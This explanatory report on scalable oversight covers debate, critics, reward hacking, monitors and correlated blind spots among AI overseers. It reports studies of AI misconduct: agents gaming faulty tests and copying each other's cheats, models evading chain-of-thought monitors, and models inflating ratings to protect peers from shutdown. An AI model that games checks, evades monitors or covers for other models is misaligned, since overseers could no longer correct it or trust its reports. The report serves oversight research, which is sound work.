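| The AI checker | 87.7% |
| The AI where it was confident, people elsewhere | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The last arrangement would leave about 167 mistakes in the 1,918 sentences, compared with about 236 for the AI alone. It worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people were right 71.3% of the time.

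People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, confidence and reasoning. When they saw only its search results and quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. But as people improved with practice, this evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. An organisation that uses a critic would therefore have to keep testing whether its staff still do better with it.

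The participants in this experiment were online workers, not trained fact-checkers, so experts might have gained less. Checking a single sentence is also much easier than checking a long piece of work by an agent.

### Critics that help a weaker AI judge

People can't read everything that AI systems produce, so researchers have also tested critics with AI judges. They usually choose a judge that is weaker than the model it judges, because a company may have to rely on an older model to check a new one.

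In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that software could check. A strong model solved each problem and argued for its solution. A copy of the same model acted as critic and said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, it also judged after hearing only the model that had produced the solution.

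Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct answers and for wrong ones. The F1 score for wrong answers, for example, combines the share of answers the judge calls wrong that really are wrong with the share of all wrong answers that it finds. If 70% of answers are correct and a judge approves every answer, it is right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 41% because it finds none of the wrong answers.

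| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

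The critic helped in three of the five pairings, although the first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In those three pairings, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic gave them something to check, such as an input that made a program fail.

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the two pairings without a gain, neither condition held. The judges checked less once a critic was involved, and summarised its view as if it were testimony. A company could test for both conditions before relying on a critic. But there were only five pairings, and the three that gained also used the most capable models, so general ability may partly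 explain the gains.

Letting the solver and critic answer each other made no measurable difference. One critique gave most of the benefit, which makes the method cheap.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a more elaborate method, in which two equally capable AI systems argue before a judge. In its usual form it works like this:

1. Researchers give two copies of a model opposite answers to a question.
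2. The copies argue for their answers over several rounds, and each can read what the other said in earlier rounds.
3. A weaker judge, human or AI, reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

A person may not be able to catch a superhuman AI system in a lie, but an equally capable AI debating against it might, and would have an incentive to do so. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, whether or not it is right. Early experiments had mixed results. Debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, which suggests that judges benefited partly from hearing it quoted.

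Two recent experiments found that debate helped human judges but a single adviser did not. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028, so a gain this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect). With a single adviser, the share did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

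By design, about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic, so debate did correct some people's mistakes. But more than four in ten were still wrong after the debate, compared with the half who would be wrong by random guessing. The study's 507 participants were also split across five experiments, so each result rests on far fewer people. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

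*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human and AI judges on disputed claims about COVID-19. The human judges' accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after they heard from a single adviser. After a debate, AI judges given human personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently than human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance. In most settings, AI judges did not improve nearly as much as human judges, and adding more AI judges did not help significantly. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less room to improve and more correct answers that a persuasive argument for the wrong side could change. Carro and colleagues conclude that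 debate is promising for human oversight, but that its success with people is no reason to trust fully automated versions.

### Critics in training

An AI judge's mistakes do more damage when a company uses the judge's ratings to train a model. The model answers questions, the judge rates the answers, and the model learns to produce answers that get high ratings. It may learn to give answers that fool the judge, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

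*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether a critic could prevent reward hacking. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also played a critic, who argued against the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so each could gain only at the other's expense. The researchers used the true answers to measure accuracy, but not to train either version.

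Without the critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. With the critic, the judge remained accurate for much longer, and the model stayed close to its best performance. The critic raised that best performance only slightly, from 72.6% of problems solved to 74.7%. A model trained with the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues think the stability matters more than the extra two points. When nobody knows the true answers, a company cannot see when accuracy has peaked and so cannot tell when to stop training.

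The critic could also fool the judge. In early trials its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors properly. When the judge was even weaker, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but adding a round in which the solver answered the critic offset this. Rebuttals may therefore be worth including in training, even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

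Mathematics is convenient for testing AI judges because the answers are known, but companies most need these judges for work without known answers, such as open-ended research.

### When the overseer is much weaker

All these methods could become less reliable as the gap between the overseer and the system it checks grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how fast this happens. They borrowed the Elo system, which chess players use to turn wins and losses into ratings. If the overseer's rating is d points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is

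p = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)).

When the two are equal, d is 0 and 10^0 is 1, so the chance is 1/2. When they differ by 200 points, 10^0.5 is about 3.16, so the chance is about 1/4.16, or 24%.

| Overseer's disadvantage | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 200 points | 24% |
| 400 points | 9% |
| 800 points | 1% |

These chances apply to ratings in the oversight task itself. A model 400 points behind in general ability may be much less far behind at catching faults. Engels and colleagues therefore had models play four games against each other and gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. They compared these with general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

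| Game | The overseer's task | How ratings changed with general ability | Predicted success when 400 points behind in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the true side | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one secret killer among them | Both improved, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault hidden in a program | Opponents improved much faster than overseers | 10.0% |
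| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | Overseers improved, opponents hardly did | 9.4% |

The best result, in Debate, is the least impressive because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, and a weak judge does little better. In the other games, random play almost never wins. The general pattern is still useful for choosing methods. Oversight holds up better in tasks where extra intelligence helps the overseer more than the opponent, as in Debate and Mafia but not Backdoor Code.

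The predictions assume that developers may use a chain of overseers, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one that is stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage over equally able opponents. With a single step, the overseer is 400 points behind in the game and succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 400 points each, the players are evenly matched at each step, so the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Four steps give 33%, but eight give only 27%, because there are more chances to fail. If the game gives overseers no advantage, extra steps only lower the chance of success.

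These percentages are not reliable forecasts for a real AI company. The weakest and strongest rated models were only 274 points apart, so the figures for a 400-point gap extend the fitted curves beyond the observed data. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and they misbehaved because the researchers told them to. The hidden faults in the programs were often obvious to people. The calculation for a chain also treats the steps as independent, although a fault that one overseer misses may also be hard for the next one to detect.

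### Monitors that watch agents at work

Critics and debates help someone judge a finished answer, while a monitor checks an agent's work for signs of misconduct, such as a command that the task doesn't need. Typically, the agent's software records each command, its result and often the reasoning the agent wrote beforehand. A second model reads the record and scores how suspicious it looks. If the score is above a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and a person or another AI system investigates.

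Monitors usually do better when they can read the agent's reasoning. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors with and without this access and found that it helped when an agent mentioned a hidden task in its reasoning but left no evidence of it in its actions. The study still relied mainly on actions, since an agent's written reasoning may be missing or may not reflect why it acted. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested an unusual kind of model that runs its input through the same layers repeatedly. Monitors that saw only the model's final answers did much worse than those that read its reasoning. In several examples, the final answer left out an explanation that was clear in the reasoning.

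A model's reasoning is useful to a monitor only if it is clear and reasonably complete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything the person would need to produce the same output. Several of the best models of October 2025 scored high on difficult problems. But the researchers measured how models reason by default, and they say developers also need separate tests with models that try to avoid detection.

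This advantage may not last, because some newer models are better at evading monitors that read their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that this problem will grow as models become more intelligent.

### Ten thousand alarms, nine real cases

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if misconduct is rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 9 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones.

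| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 990,000 |

About one alarm in 1,100 is real. If p is the share of actions that are harmful, c the share of those the monitor catches and f the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f).

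Bayes' rule gives a 0.09% chance here that a flagged action is harmful. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, so false alarms far outnumber real ones, just as the human reviewer's wrong overrides outnumbered the errors the reviewer caught.

The monitor has cut the number of actions that people need to read from a million to about 10,000, but reviewing them is still hard. A person who spends 30 seconds on each alarm needs more than ten working days to read them all, and finds a real case slightly less than once a day. Someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99.9% of the time. It would be natural for reviewers to stop paying attention, and if they recognise only six of the nine real cases, they catch six of the ten harmful actions instead of nine.

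Reducing false alarms would help the reviewers far more than catching the last harmful action. A monitor that caught all 10 would still raise about 10,000 false alarms. If it caught nine but wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless actions, it would raise about 109 alarms, and one in 12 would be real. A company can try to reach that rate by raising the monitor's threshold, but the monitor will then usually miss more harmful actions.

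Alternatively, a slower and more expensive AI investigator could recheck each alarm. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, people would have about 108 alarms to read, eight of them real. At 30 seconds each, that would take less than an hour, so they could spend much longer on each one. The company would miss about one real case that the monitor had caught. This assumes that the investigator doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the monitor.

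The reviewers' task also depends on what happens after an alarm. If the agent must stop until someone has reviewed the alarm, the original monitor interrupts 1% of all actions, and nearly all of those are harmless. If alarms go into a queue while the agent keeps working, a harmful action may be finished long before anyone reviews it.

### What companies report about their monitors

AI companies now use monitors every day. Monitors are the main oversight of agents that work inside these companies, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026). Most of the published figures come from OpenAI. Over five months, its system monitored tens of millions of records of internal coding work, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered alarms of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests. No real conversation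 triggered the highest level, reserved for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming.

That is fewer than one moderate alarm for every 10,000 records, so people could realistically investigate each alarm. In the invented example, the monitor flagged about one action in 100. OpenAI's figures show that a company can keep the number of serious alarms manageable, but they don't show how much misconduct the system missed. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others. This is encouraging, but it is a fairly easy test, because employees are unlikely to notice well-hidden misconduct.

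The system also checked actions after the agents had taken them. A faster version might eventually check them beforehand. Until then, a company using such a monitor can, like Summer Yue, see the damage too late to stop it.

OpenAI has since described a system with several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, lists them in order:

1. Activation probes look for signs of trouble in the model's internal calculations.
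2. Another model reviews the agent's work.
3. An AI agent investigates.
4. An automated investigation follows.
5. People respond.

This resembles the example, in which a second AI filters the alarms before people see them. OpenAI also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Because the testers know how many attacks they staged, these tests could provide the number missing from the earlier figures.

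Outsiders have also begun to test monitoring systems. Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents as it stood in July and found several new weaknesses (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They did not assess improvements already under way.

A monitor can't catch anything in work it doesn't cover. The UK's AI Security Institute had no monitoring designed to watch its hacking exercise in July, so even the most accurate monitor available would have made no difference. This is why monika_j and Hobbhahn want outside evaluators to check separately whether monitors cover all of a company's internal use, whether they would detect a rogue agent, and whether there is good reason to trust the monitors.

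OpenAI does not present monitoring as enough by itself. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for the Astra model, which calls the model's own alignment the main way to avoid harm when large numbers of outside customers use it, and adds, "There is no substitute for this." The card describes monitoring mainly as a way to see more of how models misbehave. A company that uses monitors this way can use a real alarm to correct the next model, even if the alarm came too late to stop the misbehavior.

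### Automated auditors

Companies would rather find a model's faults before anyone uses it. An automated auditor is an AI system that looks for these faults. It can create situations designed to bring out bad behaviour, whereas monitoring depends on what an agent happens to do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing as one of the company's three approaches, along with fixed tests and monitoring.

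*ANCHOR* (2026) describes Petri, a widely used auditor. Researchers first write down a suspicion, for example that a model will deceive a user to protect its own plans. Petri's auditor model invents a scenario that might reveal this and holds a long conversation with the model it is testing. It also simulates tools, so the tested model may treat actions such as sending emails or deleting files as real. Another program, Bloom, explores a particular kind of misbehaviour in more depth. Anthropic used similar auditing agents to look for deception and hidden goals in Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in 2025.

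An AI auditor can hold thousands of conversations with a model and vary them, which gives it two advantages over a human auditor. If the model misbehaves in one out of every 1,000 conversations of a certain kind, 1,000 such conversations have a 63% chance of revealing the misbehavior at least once, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. But if the model misbehaves only when someone mentions a particular subject, conversations about other subjects won't reveal it, however many the auditor holds.

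To test an auditor, researchers need models with faults that they know about and the auditor does not. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models. They trained each one to have a hidden behaviour and not to confess to it. Some of the behaviours were subtle and others were obvious. The researchers then gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and compared how often it identified the behaviour with each set.

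The most effective tools used other models to write many different prompts for the model under investigation, which makes sense if the main difficulty is finding the right subject to ask about. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour, so a single success rate for auditors in general would mean little. Models that had learned the behaviour from artificial documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and more thorough training against confessing made both kinds of model harder to audit.

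An AI auditor's own training can also keep it from finding faults. According to *ANCHOR*, when researchers test whether an agent would help a malicious user cause a catastrophe, existing auditors either refuse to play that user or fail to draw out the harmful behaviour. The agent then looks safer than it is. A company that receives a clean report therefore needs to know which requests the auditor made.

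It is also unclear how well success at finding implanted faults carries over to accidental ones. Accidental faults might be easier to find, because usually nobody has trained the model to deny them. But they might be harder to find, because the researchers who list suspicions for an auditor to test may not think of the right one. To catch one such fault before July 2026, they would have had to suspect that hundreds of agents would attack another company to find out how a test was graded.

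## Are AI overseers independent of the systems they watch?

A company can add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on how often the two monitors miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, the second catches 90% of what the first missed, so together they miss 1%. If they always miss the same faults, together they still miss 10%.

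Most pairs of monitors lie somewhere in between. The correlation r is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they are identical. If each monitor misses a share p of the faults, the share that both miss is

p² + r × p(1 − p).

The first term is the share both would miss if their failures were independent, and the second is the extra share they miss because their failures are correlated. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the total is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

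| Correlation | Faults that both monitors miss, out of 1,000 | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

A company that wrongly assumed independence would expect 10 faults in 1,000 to get past both monitors, when the real number might be 55.

AI overseers can fail together, or fail along with the systems they watch, for three reasons. Models with similar training have similar blind spots, agents influence one another while they work, and the company that owns the agents often owns the overseer too. A remedy for one problem may do nothing about the others.

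### Shared blind spots

An AI judge that believes the same falsehood as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how alike two models are, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. CAPA therefore compares their agreement with that of two independent models of the same accuracy:

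CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 49% of the questions and both would choose the same wrong option on 3%, so they would agree on 52% by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

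Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more like themselves (average correlation 0.84). This is partly because good models resemble good judges, but the relationship remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

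Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from 2024 or earlier and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This is a problem for AI oversight, because people need AI overseers most when a model's mistakes have become too hard for people to find. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, also found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them. On one set of multiple-choice questions given to 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random.

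Some of this overlap would also occur among people, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Shared training material probably adds to it. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models from different developers on the same questions about 300 writing systems. The models differed in accuracy, but their errors were biased in the same directions.

More judges add little if they all make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that k judges with an average correlation of r are worth:

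k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The nine judges on this panel are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more such judges would never raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority verdict was hardly more accurate than its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Unanimous verdicts from nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been wrong about once in 5,000 cases.

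Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, in a test with definite right answers.

The overlap also varies from task to task. Kohli's most similar pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model, with a correlation of 0.60. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on a different set of 62 questions. A company therefore has to measure how independent two models are on the kind of fault it wants to catch, because it cannot look this up.

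### Judges that favour their own answers

An AI judge may also prefer its own work to equally good work by another model. This is hard to measure because when a model ranks its own answer first, that answer may be the best one. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight recent models from four developers answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which.

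Every model favoured its own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. Labelling the answers with the models' names slightly weakened the bias, so it doesn't depend on a judge being told which answer is its own. The bias was about half as large in simulated conversations with patients.

AI judges also favour answers from models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four families of older open-weight models. No model judged its own answers, but judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave those answers. Much of this seems to come from familiarity. The judges tended to prefer text they found more predictable, meaning text to which they assigned a higher probability. Accounting for this shrank the family effect by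 61%, though the researchers caution that this does not prove familiarity causes the favouritism.

A model is least independent as an overseer when it reviews an action it has just taken, as coding agents often do before submitting their work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that they often rated an action as safer when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one experiment, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve code it had written after following malicious instructions hidden in the project's files. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

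An easy remedy for this bias is to run the review in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues also warn companies against testing a self-monitor only on actions it did not produce itself. The bias is much weaker in such tests, so the monitor looks better than it will be in use.

### Other developers' models and simpler tools

Using another developer's model as the checker reduces favouritism. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family, less when it came from the same family, and hardly at all when a model checked its own solutions. Strong models were also more likely to wrongly approve a solution if they or a model in their own family had produced it.

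Using an overseer from a different developer does much less to reduce shared blind spots. In the data where models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, Kim and colleagues estimated that sharing a developer raised that rate by only about two percentage points. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel went from being equivalent to 2.2 independent votes to 1.9. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found that panels of monitors with different origins were no better at detecting sabotaged code than panels with the same origin, and that the skill of the individual monitors mattered more.

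Skill can matter more than variety. By the formula, two monitors that each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, together miss 5.5%. A single monitor that misses 5% does slightly better than the pair. A company that watches its agents with its own model should therefore consider using a rival's model, unless it is much worse at the job.

It could also add a much simpler check. Suppose a crude tool catches only 60% of faults, but its misses are independent of the first monitor's. If the first monitor misses 10% of faults, the two together miss 4%, compared with 5.5% for two monitors that each miss 10% and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5. The simpler check could be a fixed rule that blocks connections to unknown addresses, which doesn't favour any system and which an agent can't persuade to make an exception. It could also be an activation probe like those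 OpenAI already uses.

However, this calculation assumes the independence that the company needs to show. Goel, Kim, Kohli and their colleagues compared language models with one another, so their results don't measure how independent a rule or a probe would be. The faults that a good monitor misses are likely to be subtle, and a crude tool may be especially bad at catching subtle faults. It may also raise many more false alarms.

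### When cheating spreads

Agents that work together can pick up misconduct from one another without any change in their training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program and check it against tests, one of which was faulty and would reject a correct program. Its instructions were to report any task it couldn't complete and not to tailor its code to the tests. Honest agents either submitted a correct program or reported the problem, while cheating agents wrote code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

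In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Vaid varied what the record contained and whether it labelled each piece of work as accepted or rejected. These results come from several of the experiments, all with the same OpenAI model:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
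| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Rejecting a cheat therefore helped, but a third of the agents who saw a rejected cheat still cheated. The record had shown them code that passed the faulty test, even though the reviewer rejected it. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted.

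Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. It reached only 12% in networks where planted honest agents warned the others about the faulty test.

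Warnings worked much better before anyone had accepted the cheat. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid has not tested that.

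Cheating does not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and in the networks there was no cheating on the second problem. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single model, and all used programming problems with a faulty test, so the exact percentages may not apply to other work.

Most of these agents were workers, not overseers. The AI reviewer approved only one of the 172 cheats it read, so its judgement stayed independent while cheating spread among the workers. But that spread makes an overseer's blind spots more dangerous. If 100 agents copy a cheat that a monitor can't recognise, the monitor misses it 100 times, and so does a second monitor with the same blind spot.

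Something similar happened at Google DeepMind without a planted cheater. One of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs found a way to change what a theorem's symbols meant, so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents objected, for example by warning others or filing complaints, but had no tools to stop the cheating.

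The agents that attacked Hugging Face also shared their methods on an unsanctioned message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have changed the agents' behaviour less than it seems. Vaid's experiments don't have this problem, because the researcher decided which agents saw a cheat.

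### Models that protect other models

An overseer might recognise a fault and not report it. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight leading models tasks in which doing the job honestly would lead to another model being shut down or deleted. All eight sometimes acted to prevent this, for example by rating the other model higher than it deserved. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompts did not mention protecting the other model. The effect was stronger when the overseer had a record of good cooperation with the other model.

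*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on the LessWrong forum, found an effect in the same direction in five models, although its size sometimes differed a lot from the original. When the replication replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad assessment, the overseers protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems, and the behaviour looks more like the leniency of a manager who doesn't want to get a colleague fired.

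That is somewhat reassuring, but a lenient overseer still gives people false information. A company could avoid telling the overseer about its past cooperation with the system it assesses and about what will happen to that system. Withholding the history would probably reduce the effect but not remove it, since models also protected others when their past cooperation had gone badly. The scenarios were invented, so they don't show how often an overseer in a real company would protect another model.

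### When one company owns both

A company that runs both the agents and their overseer chooses the overseer's model, sets the threshold for an alarm and decides what to tell the public. Even a perfectly accurate overseer is of limited use to outsiders if the company can ignore its alarms. Delaying a release costs money, so the company has a reason to set a lenient threshold. Having an independent organization run the overseer might change that incentive, but using a more independent model would not.

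There is good evidence from pollution auditing that how auditors are hired and paid affects what they report. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, and the auditors were human, but AI companies that choose their own assessors create much the same problem. A public agency could copy the arrangement by assigning the operators of AI overseers and paying them from a levy on the companies. Embedded assessors still work inside AI companies only with the companies' consent.

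Shared training remains a problem even when an outsider operates the AI overseer. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had carried it out. A regulator that rented its overseer from the company it regulated would have the same problem.

People can provide a check that does not come from a language model. Kohli estimates that a panel of people is worth about twice as many independent votes as the AI panel, but this measures how independent people are of one another, not of AI. To stay independent of the AI, people should judge a case before they see the AI's verdict. In Google DeepMind's experiment, people relied too much on the AI fact-checker when they saw its conclusion and reasoning.

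A company would learn little from random human checks about whether its monitors are independent. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 actions are faulty and two monitors both miss the same 55. A person who rereads 1,000 randomly chosen actions that neither monitor flagged will probably find one fault or none.

Testers could answer the question with much less work by planting known faults. If they planted 200, two monitors that each miss 10% would both miss about two of the faults if their misses were independent, and about 11 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. Somebody outside the company should choose the faults, because the company's staff may think only of the kinds they already built the monitors to catch.
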